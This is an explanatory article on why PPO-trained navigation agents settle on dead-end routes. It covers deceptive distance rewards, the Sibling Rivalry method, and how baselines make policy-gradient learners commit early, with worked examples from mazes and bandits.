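# Premature exploitation and local optima in policy-gradient training: why PPO agents settle on dead-end routes in navigation tasks

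## What does it mean for a navigation agent to get stuck?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. One standard task is navigation, in which the agent has to get from a starting point to a goal, often without a map. Many navigation agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the agent's behaviour in the direction estimated to raise its reward. The best known of these methods is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO has produced very good navigators, but some agents trained with it settle on a route that doesn't reach the goal and take it in every episode.

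Suppose the goal is three metres straight ahead of the agent, and a wall two metres ahead blocks the direct path. The wall has an opening well off to one side. The agent's reward increases as its straight-line distance to the goal decreases. Walking straight ahead therefore brings a decent reward but ends at the wall. The only route to the goal goes through the opening, and it starts by leading away from the goal. After training, the agent walks up to the wall every time and stays there.

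Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, trained a navigator for a 25 cm walking robot in an S-shaped maze. The maze measures 2 metres by 1.2, but its internal walls force a path of about 4.8 metres. They report that, with a reward for straight-line closeness to the goal, the policy heads directly for the goal and presses against the nearest wall. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, used PPO and a similar reward to steer a point through a two-dimensional maze. Across five runs, the agent learned to exploit a corridor along the top of the maze and never reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, attribute the problem to measuring distance as if the walls were not there. Roboticists call this trap a "local minimum". To escape it, according to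 *Local-Minimum Escaper* (2026), the robot may have to move away from the goal for a while before it can approach.

PPO agents can still learn to navigate well. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained a PPO agent for 2.5 billion steps in simulated buildings and rewarded it for reducing its walking distance to the goal, measured around walls. In buildings it had never seen, with no map, the agent failed in about one episode in a thousand and came within 3% of the performance of an oracle that knows the shortest path. Whether a PPO agent gets stuck therefore depends on the circumstances, and describing them requires some terms.

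### States, returns and advantages

At each discrete time step, the agent observes a *state* (say, its position and the direction of the goal), picks an *action* (a move or a turn) and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, writes it as

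$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A common choice is 0.99. That looks close to no discounting at all, but it compounds. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The trained navigator in Singh and Makhabel's maze needed about 350 steps to reach the exit, and at that distance a reward counts for about 3%.

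The *value function* $V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ if it keeps following its current policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state. If the agent collects an average return of 5 from a certain spot, and turning left there raises the average to 7, then turning left has an advantage of +2.

Both quantities depend on the current policy. The advantage of stepping away from the wall measures the effect of taking that one step and then following the policy as it stands. If that policy usually leads the agent to the wall, the agent will turn around and walk back, having wasted time. The step can therefore have a negative advantage even if it begins an excellent route.

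### The policy gradient

A policy in modern practice is a neural network with many adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. A policy-gradient method estimates how the expected return would change with each parameter and moves all of them a little way uphill. The usual estimate, in the form that Schulman and colleagues give, is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

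Here $N$ is the number of steps in a batch of experience, so the formula takes an average over the batch. $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action the agent took at step $t$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that state. The update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse, and the push is larger when the result was further from what was expected.

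Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, states the standard guarantee that gradient ascent reaches a local maximum, a point higher than everything near it, if the steps are small enough and the function is well-behaved. Reaching the highest point overall takes stronger assumptions about the function's shape, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for a neural network steering a robot through a maze.

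The average in the formula covers only states the agent visited and actions it took. This kind of learning is called *on-policy* because the agent learns from experience collected by its current policy or a very recent version of it. Off-policy methods store old experience and keep learning from it. An on-policy agent that stops entering a corridor soon has no data about it.

### One PPO training cycle

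The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, makes one update from each batch of experience and throws the batch away. PPO gets more out of the same data. The settings of Singh and Makhabel show what a cycle looks like:

1. The current policy runs in 128 copies of the maze for 256 steps each, which yields a batch of 32,768 steps.
2. The algorithm estimates an advantage for every step. A second network, the critic, supplies the value estimates. In the simplest version the advantage is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the state the agent landed in, minus the value of the state it left.
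3. The algorithm goes through the batch six times in portions of 512 steps and updates the policy after each portion. That makes 384 small updates from one batch.
4. It discards the batch, and the updated policy goes out to collect a new one.

Singh and Makhabel ran this cycle 2,000 times, for about 65 million steps in all.

The third step carries a risk. After a few dozen updates the policy is no longer the one that collected the data, and the advantages describe a policy that has ceased to exist. PPO deals with this by tracking, for each action in the batch, the ratio between its probability now and its probability when the agent took it:

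$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio starts at 1. The algorithm then maximises the *clipped objective*

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is again an average over the batch and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. The term $\rho_t \hat A_t$ is the policy gradient again in another form: it grows when good actions become more likely and bad ones less so. The clip term caps the gain. If an action with a positive advantage had probability 0.50 when the agent took it, the objective stops improving once that probability reaches 0.60, so this action gives no further reason to push. For an action with a negative advantage the corresponding floor is 0.40. Taking the minimum of the two terms makes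 the cap one-sided. When an update has moved a probability the wrong way, so that a good action has become rarer, the loss counts in full and the gradient pulls the probability back.

All of this is meant to keep training stable, although the cap has side effects on actions the policy rarely tries. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The same algorithm without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random, because it did very badly on one task.

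The full objective has two more parts. One trains the critic by penalising its errors (it matters here when policy and critic share a network). The other is an optional bonus for *entropy*, which measures how random the policy's choice of action is:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

An agent that picks among four moves with equal probability has an entropy of about 1.39. If it picks one move 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropy is about 0.17. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, so that it keeps trying different moves. Not everyone uses it. Schulman and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 for Atari games and left it out for the robot tasks, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar train their grid-world navigators with a weight of zero, following a published set of defaults.

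### Flat and hierarchical agents

So far the agent has been *flat*, meaning that one policy picks a basic action at every step. In a *hierarchical* agent, a higher-level policy picks a subgoal or a skill ("head east", "go to the door"), and a lower-level policy carries it out over several steps before the higher level chooses again. A skill, together with rules for when it can start and when it ends, is called an *option*.

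A system trained with PPO can be hierarchical in one respect and flat in another. In Singh and Makhabel's robot, a navigator sets a new speed and turning rate twenty times a second, and a separate walking policy turns these into movements of 14 joints. The robot is still flat in how it finds a route, because nothing above the navigator decides which corridor to head for.

Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, found that flat PPO agents solved all three standard mazes tested, given enough training. They then built a harder maze in the shape of a G, where the agent starts close to the goal but behind a wall, and the best path leads away from the goal before turning back towards it. The flat agents' success rate in this maze stayed at zero.

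### Local optimum and premature exploitation

People describe the agent at the wall in two ways, often in the same breath, and the two are different claims.

A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy has a higher return. Whether a policy is a local optimum depends on the set of possible policies and their returns, not on how an agent is trained.

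*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses an example small enough to work out in full. The agent is in one of two places, left or right, and has two actions, "go left" and "go right". Moving between the places carries a penalty of 2, staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per step, and staying on the right carries no penalty. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, the probability of choosing "go right", which must be the same in both places. The discount factor is 0.8, and 60% of episodes start on the left.

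Always going right is the best policy, with an expected discounted cost of 1.2, compared with 5.4 for always going left. But if an agent that always goes left starts going right very occasionally, its expected cost rises. Crossing over adds a cost of 2, and because the agent still nearly always goes left, it usually comes straight back, which adds another 2. If the agent goes right with probability $\theta$, its expected cost is $5.4 + 7.8\theta - 12\theta^2$, which climbs to about 6.7 near $\theta = 0.32$ and drops below 5.4 only when $\theta$ passes 0.65. An agent that starts below 0.32 and follows the slope downward therefore ends up always going left.

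The example clearly resembles the wall, but it depends on a policy that must treat both places alike. A navigation agent can usually tell places apart, so a separate argument is needed to establish whether it faces the same kind of hump.

*Premature exploitation* means concentrating on the best behaviour found so far before trying the alternatives enough to judge them. The term describes the course of learning, including what the agent tried, in what order, and how fast it narrowed its choices. Anzalone uses "premature convergence" for much the same thing when explaining why some algorithms reward entropy.

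Premature exploitation and local optima can each occur without the other. Suppose a machine has two levers, one giving a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 2. If $p$ is the probability of pulling the better lever, the average reward is $1 + p$, which rises all the way to $p = 1$, so there is no suboptimal local optimum. A learner can still happen to pull the worse lever several times at the start, come to favor it, and almost stop pulling the other. In DeWeese and Qu's example, the agent gets stuck in a local optimum even though its gradient is exact. The gradient already captures the effect of every small change the agent could make, so collecting more data would not change its direction.

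Trott and colleagues connect the two by calling a local optimum "stable" if further training leads into it from a whole region of surrounding policies. (Their local optimum is a place where episodes end, such as the foot of the wall, whereas the definition above refers to a policy.) On this view, getting stuck depends on both whether a trap exists and whether early training brings the agent's policy into that region.

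### Stuck, or never started?

An agent that walks to the wall has learned to do so because standing there yields more reward than wandering about. Its return rose during training, then levelled off below what the long route would yield. The return of an agent that has learned nothing stays at the level of random behaviour. This is the typical outcome with a *sparse reward*, which the agent gets only on reaching the goal. Until it reaches the goal by chance, every episode returns zero, so the policy gradient has no information about which actions are better.

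The success rate is zero in both cases, so we distinguish them by the return. In two small game tasks from Henaff and colleagues, the baseline agents got stuck, and further training did not help. In one task, the agent fights a horde of zombies and has to retreat now and then to heal. The baselines quickly reached about five kills and stopped improving. In the other, the agent has a few moments to collect gold before taking a staircase that ends the episode. Close to 28 points are available, but the baselines settled at 20 or 23, some only collecting gold and others going straight for the stairs.

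A plateau alone doesn't show that an agent is stuck, though, because successful training has one too. We also have to know that a better route exists. When Singh and Makhabel replaced the straight-line reward with one for progress along the known path, the average reward stayed at about −0.5 for the first 200 cycles. The success rate then climbed from zero to about 100% by cycle 800, and after that the agent only smoothed its turns.

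Training must also run long enough before we can call an agent stuck. Wijmans and colleagues studied a task on which earlier work had stopped at 75 million steps, while the agents were still improving. Their own agents did not level off before a billion steps.

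## Why does a reward for getting closer lead into a dead end?

Suppose the agent at the wall is rewarded only at the end of the episode. It gets +1 if it has reached the goal, and otherwise minus its straight-line distance from the goal in metres. Walking straight ahead gives a return of −1, because the agent stops at the wall, one metre from the goal. Going all the way round through the opening gives +1. But an agent that sets out for the opening and takes a wrong turn will still be far from the goal when time runs out. If it ends up eight metres away, its return is −8.

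The detour is the better route only for an agent that can complete it. Suppose that takes five right choices in a row, and that the agent gets each one right with probability $q$. It completes the detour with probability $q^5$, so the average return from setting out is

$$q^5 \cdot 1 + (1 - q^5)\cdot(-8) = 9q^5 - 8$$

An untrained agent that picks between two options at random has $q = 0.5$. It completes one detour in 32 and averages −7.72, so the wall looks much better. Practice helps, but slowly:

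| Chance of each right choice | Detours completed | Average return of setting out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 3% | −7.72 |
| 0.80 | 33% | −5.05 |
| 0.90 | 59% | −2.69 |
| 0.95 | 77% | −1.04 |
| 0.97 | 86% | −0.27 |
| 1.00 | 100% | +1.00 |

The detour has a higher average return than walking into the wall when $9q^5 - 8 > -1$, which means $q^5 > 7/9$, or about 95% accuracy at each choice. An agent that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time still does better on average by walking into the wall.

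A policy-gradient method uses these averages to update the agent. If the agent starts by choosing each route half the time, its average return is −4.36. Walking straight ahead has an advantage of +3.36 and setting out for the opening has an advantage of −3.36, so the update makes the agent set out less often. A completed detour scores 5.36 above the average and pushes the agent towards setting out, but for each one there are 31 failures that score 3.64 below the average. The agent would learn to prefer the wall even without bad luck or noisy estimates, because at this level of skill the wall is the better choice.

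The break-even point depends on three returns: $W$ for the wall, $F$ for a failed detour and $S$ for a successful one. With $n$ choices along the way, the detour pays when

$$q^n > \frac{W - F}{S - F}$$

If a failed detour ended only two metres from the goal, 80% accuracy would be enough. If the detour took ten choices, the agent would need 97.5%. A sparse reward makes $W$ and $F$ equal, so the detour is better at any accuracy above zero. That removes the trap, but 31 of the untrained agent's 32 attempts then earn no reward, and in a maze with twenty choices it would succeed about once in a million attempts. People add a distance reward because success is so rare without one.

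### Deceptive rewards

Researchers call a reward like this deceptive. *Superstition in the Network* (2019), a study of how deep reinforcement learning copes with misleading games, defines deceptive games as those whose designers built the reward structure to lead away from the optimal policy. One example is a game in which learning to collect early rewards curtails further exploration. A distance reward gives the wrong value to intermediate stages, though nobody designs it to mislead. In the example above, it leaves the best policy unchanged, since going round still has the highest return.

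The problem is older than PPO and doesn't depend on learning from rewards. Richthofer and Wiskott (2018), in *Global Navigation Using Predictable and Slow Feature Analysis in Multiroom Environments*, describe a controller that moves as close to the goal as it can at every step. It works locally, but easily gets stuck when there are obstacles or several rooms. They change how the controller measures distance so that the goal is the only optimum and reducing the distance at each step always leads there. Straight-line distance has this property in an empty room, but loses it when a wall is added. Shortest-path distance has it in any maze, so it is an obvious candidate for a better reward.

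Planning ahead does not guarantee escape either. In *Branching Time Active Inference*, Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2021) tested an agent that solves mazes by searching a tree of possible future actions. It too was vulnerable to local minima, though searching deeper and giving it better preferences about where to be both helped.

Off-policy methods can fall into the same trap. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) used a straight-line distance reward in point mazes with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards randomness. The paper plots where the last 50 episodes of each run ended and reports that its modified agent avoided several dead ends on the way to the target. In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), SAC settled at a goal near the start of a simulated hallway, even though that goal gave a reward of at most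 0.1 and another at the far end gave 1.0. Each goal had a graded reward around it, and no barrier stood between them.

To escape a dead end, the agent may only have to move slightly farther from the goal. In Singh and Makhabel's maze, a robot pressed against the first wall is roughly 1.76 metres from the goal, according to the published measurements. The gap begins about 25 centimetres to one side, and moving there along the wall adds only about two centimetres to that distance. But a single random sidestep isn't enough, because the robot covers at most 1.5 centimetres per step. It has to turn side-on to the goal and hold that course for about seventeen steps before it gains anything.

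### PPO in a maze

Trott and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration of PPO getting stuck in this way. Their reward has the same form as the one in the example. The agent receives 1 if it finishes within a set distance of the goal, and otherwise minus its final distance from the goal. This reward takes no extra knowledge to set up, because defining success already requires a measure of distance.

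They applied the distance penalty only at the last step because, as they explain in a reply to reviewers published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applying it at every step may change which policy is best. Suppose an episode lasts up to 30 steps and the detour takes 20, at an average of four metres from the goal. With a penalty at every step, the agent loses about 80 points by taking the detour but only about 30 by standing at the wall, about one metre from the goal. Standing at the wall is then the best policy, so better training would not move the agent.

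Their simplest task is a bent circular track. The agent moves along it for five steps and gets its reward for where it finishes. One point on the track is closer to the goal than the stretches on either side of it, but it isn't the goal. Over training, the agent's finishing positions bunched up at that point. Trott and colleagues then marked the point by hand as an "anti-goal", a place to avoid, and changed the reward for an unsuccessful episode to

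$$r' = \min\left[0,\ -d(s, g) + d(s, \bar g)\right]$$

where $d(s,g)$ is the distance from the final position $s$ to the goal $g$, and $d(s,\bar g)$ is the distance from $s$ to the anti-goal $\bar g$. With this reward the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

Marking the spot by hand is easy on a track with one trap, but the two-dimensional point maze has many. The maze is a ten-by-ten grid of squares, joined so that exactly one path connects any two squares. The agent starts near the bottom left, the goal is near the top right, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent sees its own coordinates and those of the goal but not the walls, which it discovers only by running into them. The agent that got stuck in the top corridor was trained with an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.025.

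A second maze is U-shaped, with the start at one end and the goal at the other. The agent is an "ant", a simulated four-legged robot, with a hierarchical policy whose higher level chooses a nearby target point every 20 steps. Both levels were trained with PPO. With the distance reward, the higher-level policy still couldn't get past the wall.

Trott and colleagues also tried methods that learn from the sparse reward alone. A curiosity module adds a reward for transitions that a separate network predicts badly. Random network distillation is a related technique. Hindsight Experience Replay, an off-policy method, relabels a failed episode as if the place the agent reached had been the goal. The table shows in how many of five runs the agent found the goal with each method.

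| Method | Point maze | U-shaped ant maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| PPO, Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| PPO, curiosity module | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Hindsight Experience Replay | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Random network distillation | 0 of 5 | no result given |

Five runs are too few to rank the methods in the middle, and the three hindsight runs that found the goal in the ant maze never reached a high success rate. The difference between the first two rows is much less likely to be due to chance. If the two rewards were equally good, a split of five against none would occur in fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

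### A trap without a wall

The third task has no barrier. The agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all of them off at the start, and can toggle the pixel it is on. It has 50 steps to reproduce a given picture exactly. The distance is the number of pixels that differ from the picture.

Unlike straight-line distance in a maze, this distance never has to increase on the way to the goal, because the agent can always reduce it by switching some pixel. PPO with the distance reward still made no progress in any of the five runs. Early in training the agent switches pixels more or less at random, and most of the pixels should stay off. If the picture has 20 lit pixels out of 169, a random switch on the blank grid is right about 12% of the time and increases the distance by 0.76 on average, so the agent soon learns not to switch anything.

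This is the running example with a different threshold. Switching a pixel increases reward on average once the agent is right more than half the time, but the agent can't become that accurate if it has stopped switching. So even with a good measure of distance, the agent can get trapped because its own mistakes make the right kind of action look bad.

The comparison methods performed differently on this task than in the mazes. Hindsight Experience Replay, which had done badly in the point maze, learned the task quickly. Deep Q-learning, another off-policy method, learned it gradually, but only when it was rewarded at every step. Trott and colleagues suggest that both methods benefit from forced exploration because they take some random actions regardless of what the policy has learned. Curiosity failed, they suggest, because producing many different pictures teaches the agent little about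 how its actions relate to the picture it needs.

A larger-scale building task in Minecraft gave a similar result. The agent has to place blocks to match one of 4,806 target structures, and the distance is the number of blocks that differ. With the plain distance reward, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

### Sibling Rivalry

Trott and colleagues propose a remedy, Sibling Rivalry, that finds the anti-goals automatically. It relies on the fact that training pulls the agent towards whichever of its finishing positions is nearest the goal, so if there is a trap, whichever of two attempts finishes nearer the goal will tend to end in it.

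1. The agent runs two episodes from the same start, with the same goal and the same policy. These are the siblings. Because the policy is partly random, they usually end in different places.
2. The algorithm recalculates both rewards with the formula for $r'$, using each sibling's final position as the anti-goal for the other. An episode that reaches the goal still gets 1.
3. The sibling that finished farther from the goal always goes into the training batch. The closer one goes in only if it reached the goal or if the two finished within a set distance of each other. This distance is the inclusion threshold, $\epsilon$ (it has nothing to do with PPO's clipping range).
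4. PPO, or another on-policy method, updates the policy from the batch.

In the running example, if both siblings stop at the wall, each is one metre from the goal and zero metres from its anti-goal, so each gets −1. If one stops at the wall and the other fails on the detour, 7.5 metres away, the failed detour gets −8 + 7.5, or −0.5. Without the anti-goal term, it would score seven points worse than stopping at the wall. With it, the failed detour scores slightly better than either sibling does when both stop at the wall. The exact layout doesn't matter much, because by the triangle inequality a failed detour with a sibling at the wall can never score below −1.

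The same pair shows why the third step drops the closer sibling. The episode that ends at the wall is far from its anti-goal, so it would get 0, the maximum for a failure. Training on it would still teach the agent to go to the wall. If the threshold is below 7.5 metres, the algorithm leaves that episode out.

Once one sibling reaches the goal, the goal becomes the anti-goal for the other. The two distances in the formula then almost cancel (not exactly, because success only requires getting near enough), so a failed attempt earns about 0 wherever it ends. An agent that usually succeeds is therefore learning from something close to the plain sparse reward of the original task.

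The critic receives the anti-goal as an input because the reward it predicts depends on the anti-goal. The policy doesn't receive it, so the trained agent can work without a sibling.

### How far the remedy goes

The method's success depends on the inclusion threshold. Trott and colleagues tried every whole number from 0 to 10 in the ten-by-ten point maze, and only the intermediate settings worked. At low settings, the algorithm discarded too many of the closer episodes, and the siblings drifted apart while making slow progress towards the goal. At high settings, it kept too many, and the agent went back to the corridor at the top of the maze. The main experiments used a threshold of 5 in the point maze and 10 in the ant maze. In the pixel task, keeping both siblings every time worked best.

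A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) called the method novel but insufficiently analysed, and asked how it would handle a long narrow corridor with the start at one end and the goal at the other. The concern makes sense, because pushing the siblings apart could easily work against walking towards the goal. The published paper tests straight corridors and U-shaped mazes of several lengths. The agent learned quickly in the corridors, and in the longest one it did so at every threshold tested.

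The U-shaped mazes were harder. In the longest of them, nearly every position is farther from the goal than the dead end is, so almost the whole route around looks worse than staying in the dead end. Sibling Rivalry still did fairly well there, but only with a carefully chosen threshold, and the range of workable settings shrank as the maze grew longer. This is a real weakness, because the method is meant to spare people from tuning a reward for each problem, yet the mazes with the worst traps need the most tuning. Curiosity and hindsight relabelling did worse, failing in both the longest U-shaped maze and the longest corridor, which has no trap.

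The agent also has to complete whole episodes before each update, and the method as described needs two episodes with the same start and goal. But when the two starting points were drawn independently, the agent learned faster in the point maze and about as fast in the pixel task.

*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) raises the more basic objection that adding anti-goals can keep introducing new local optima, with no guarantee of ever solving the original problem. If a fixed anti-goal is placed at the foot of the wall in the running example, an agent that stops four metres along the wall gets −0.12, whichever side it is on. If the opening is on the right and there is a corner on the left, that corner is a new place to get stuck.

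Trott and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed anti-goal may defeat itself in this way. Their anti-goal moves with the agent. Once both siblings finish in the corner, each is the other's anti-goal and their reward falls to about −4.1. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but the agent could still, in principle, go from one bad place to another. The paper presents the formal argument in its appendix as a hypothesis about how training behaves, and the case for the method is mainly experimental.

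### Later tests

A different group, Nath, Ray and colleagues, later ran the published Sibling Rivalry code with its original settings in the same point maze, for three runs of 20,000 episodes (*SIBRE*, 2020). They then added their own reward at the end of each episode, equal to the episode's return minus a running average of the agent's past returns. The agent with this addition reached the optimal policy sooner. They also remark that plain PPO fails in this maze, but their plot compares Sibling Rivalry with and without the extra reward. The experiment supports the claim that Sibling Rivalry works in this maze, but because it reused both the code and the maze, it doesn't show how well the method works in other mazes.

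Henaff and colleagues tested this trap more recently in a G-shaped maze. At each step, the agent's reward is the decrease in its straight-line distance to the goal. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so they rank routes in the same order as a single reward of that amount at the end. An agent that starts right behind the wall can gain almost nothing by moving closer, but it can lose a lot by setting out around the wall. The flat agents failed in all ten runs, even with extra rewards for moving in each direction.

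The same kind of agent did solve a standard U-shaped maze, so a barrier between start and goal doesn't always stop PPO from reaching the goal. One likely reason is that the start and goal in the standard maze change from episode to episode, whereas Henaff and colleagues kept both fixed in the G-maze. Trott and colleagues noticed the same effect when they designed their ant maze. They kept all the goals at the far end because earlier versions of the task had placed goals throughout the maze, which makes it considerably easier. With goals scattered along the route, an agent can earn a good return for getting the first one or two choices right, and it doesn't have to master all five before the detour improves its return.

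## Why does early success make the agent stop trying other routes?

Suppose each training batch contains 100 episodes that start in front of the wall. If the agent has a 50% probability of setting out for the opening, the next update draws on about 50 attempts at the detour. If earlier updates have cut that probability to 1%, the agent makes one attempt per batch on average, and 37% of batches contain none. At 0.1%, 90% of batches contain none.

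On-policy learning is a feedback loop. The policy determines which routes the agent tries, the returns from those routes determine the update, and the update changes the policy. An unskilled agent gets a better average return at the wall, so its early updates favour the wall, and after each one it tries the detour less often and collects less data about it. The same thing can happen even when the detour has the better average return, because a few unlucky choices early in training can be enough to push the updates toward the wall.

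Most of the theory concerns a simpler problem, the *multi-armed bandit*, which resembles the machine with two levers described earlier. The agent pulls one of several arms, receives a reward, and the episode ends. The usual policy is a *softmax*, which gives each arm $a$ a score $\theta(a)$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(a')}}$$

With this policy, the gradient for an arm's score is $\pi(a)\,(r(a) - V)$, where $r(a)$ is the arm's reward and $V$ is the average reward under the current policy. Because of the factor $\pi(a)$, an arm the agent rarely pulls has a small gradient even if it pays well. If an arm pays 0.3 more than the average, its gradient is 0.15 when the agent pulls it half the time and 0.003 when the agent pulls it 1% of the time.

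### What counts as a good result

A policy-gradient method can subtract a number $b$, the *baseline*, from the return before computing the update. The update is then proportional to $(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$. This makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a) = 0$$

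A baseline usually serves to make the updates less noisy, but it also determines whether a mediocre result counts as good. Suppose reaching the goal returns 1, stopping at the wall returns 0.7 and wandering returns 0. With a baseline of 0.5, an episode that ends at the wall scores +0.2, so the update makes the agent more likely to go there again. With a baseline of 0.85, it scores −0.15, so the update makes the agent less likely to do so.

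Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested the effect in a three-armed bandit with these same rewards: 1, 0.7 and 0. They used *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. For a softmax policy, this amounts to adding

$$\alpha\,\frac{r - b}{\pi(a)}$$

to the score of the arm the agent pulled, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Dividing by the probability compensates for rarity, so an arm that the agent pulls one time in a hundred gets a push a hundred times as large.

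The agent started out pulling the best arm 0.6% of the time, the middle arm 12% and the worst arm 88%. Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, then tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it. These two give the same variance, because the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline. They plotted 15 runs for each. With the higher baseline, every run ended on the best arm. With the lower one, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the arm that pays 0.7.

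A low baseline leads to behaviour called *committal*. Most results score above the baseline, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. If the baseline is high, most results score below it, and the agent becomes more likely to try something else.

The least noisy baseline also led some runs to the middle arm. Chung and colleagues prove that this can happen with positive probability, because the baseline can fall below 0.7. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids the problem, since every pull makes the best arm more likely. Pulling the best arm raises its probability directly, and pulling either of the others lowers the pulled arm's probability, which leaves more for the rest. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two best rewards in advance.

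A more practical baseline is the average reward $V$, which PPO's critic tries to estimate. With this baseline, the plotted runs all reached the best arm, although they could be slow. The middle arm still scores well early on, because $V$ starts at only about 0.09 and a reward of 0.7 therefore scores +0.61. Its score turns negative only when $V$ rises above 0.7, which requires the agent to pull the best arm at least 2.3 times as often as the worst one. In the maze, each trip to the wall would make the next one slightly more likely until the agent was reaching the goal more than twice as often as it wandered about.

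### Choosing the worse arm forever

An even simpler bandit shows how quickly pulling an arm can make the policy favor it. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the probability of pulling the better arm is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. With natural policy gradient, step size $\alpha$ and baseline $b$, pulling the better arm adds $\alpha(1-b)/p$ to $\theta$, and pulling the worse arm adds $\alpha b/(1-p)$. If $b$ is negative, pulling the worse arm lowers $\theta$, which makes the policy more likely to pull that arm again.

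Chung and colleagues ran this bandit with a baseline of −1 and three step sizes, with 100 runs of 200 steps for each step size. The agent ended up on the worse arm in 5% of runs with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

They also prove that the agent can pull the worse arm at every step forever. Their Proposition 1 states that if the starting parameter $\theta_0$ is zero or less and the baseline is negative, the probability of this is at least

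$$\left(1 - e^{\theta_0}\right)\left(1 - e^{\theta_0 + \alpha b}\right)^{-1/(\alpha b)}$$

Take a starting parameter of −1, a step size of 1 and a baseline of −1. The bound is then $(1 - e^{-1})(1 - e^{-2})$, or about 0.55. The exact probability comes from following the unlucky run and multiplying the chances of each pull:

| Pull | $\theta$ before the pull | Chance of the worse arm | Chance of only the worse arm so far |
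| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.00 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | −2.37 | 91.4% | 66.8% |
| 3 | −3.46 | 97.0% | 64.8% |
| 4 | −4.49 | 98.9% | 64.1% |
| 5 | −5.50 | 99.6% | 63.8% |

The last column levels off at about 0.64, so nearly two runs in three never try the better arm. The runs that do try it almost always do so within the first three pulls. If the agent pulls the better arm first, the probability of choosing that arm jumps from 27% to 99.8%.

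The baseline causes this result. If the agent subtracts the average reward, which is 0.27 at the start, pulling the worse arm scores −0.27, and the probability of the better arm rises from 27% to 35% instead of falling to under 9%, as it does with a baseline of −1. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would also work here, because both pulls would then increase $\theta$.

Chung and colleagues also show that whether the agent gets trapped depends on which policy collects the data. They keep the natural gradient but let a separate policy choose the arms, and they reweight the results to correct for the difference between the two policies. If the smallest probability in the separate policy shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps, the learned policy converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline. This works because the agent keeps sampling every arm, even those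 the learned policy has made unlikely.

### How fast is too fast?

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a quantity that can be calculated for any algorithm. The calculation supposes that the agent pulls one arm, $a$, at every step, and asks how quickly the probability of all the other arms shrinks. If it shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$, the *committal rate* is $\alpha$ (which here is an exponent, not the step size). More exactly, it is the upper limit of the exponents $\alpha$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

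$$1 - \pi_t(a) \le \frac{C}{t^{\alpha}} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

The rate is 0 for an algorithm that never changes its policy and infinite for one that shrinks the probability of the other arms exponentially.

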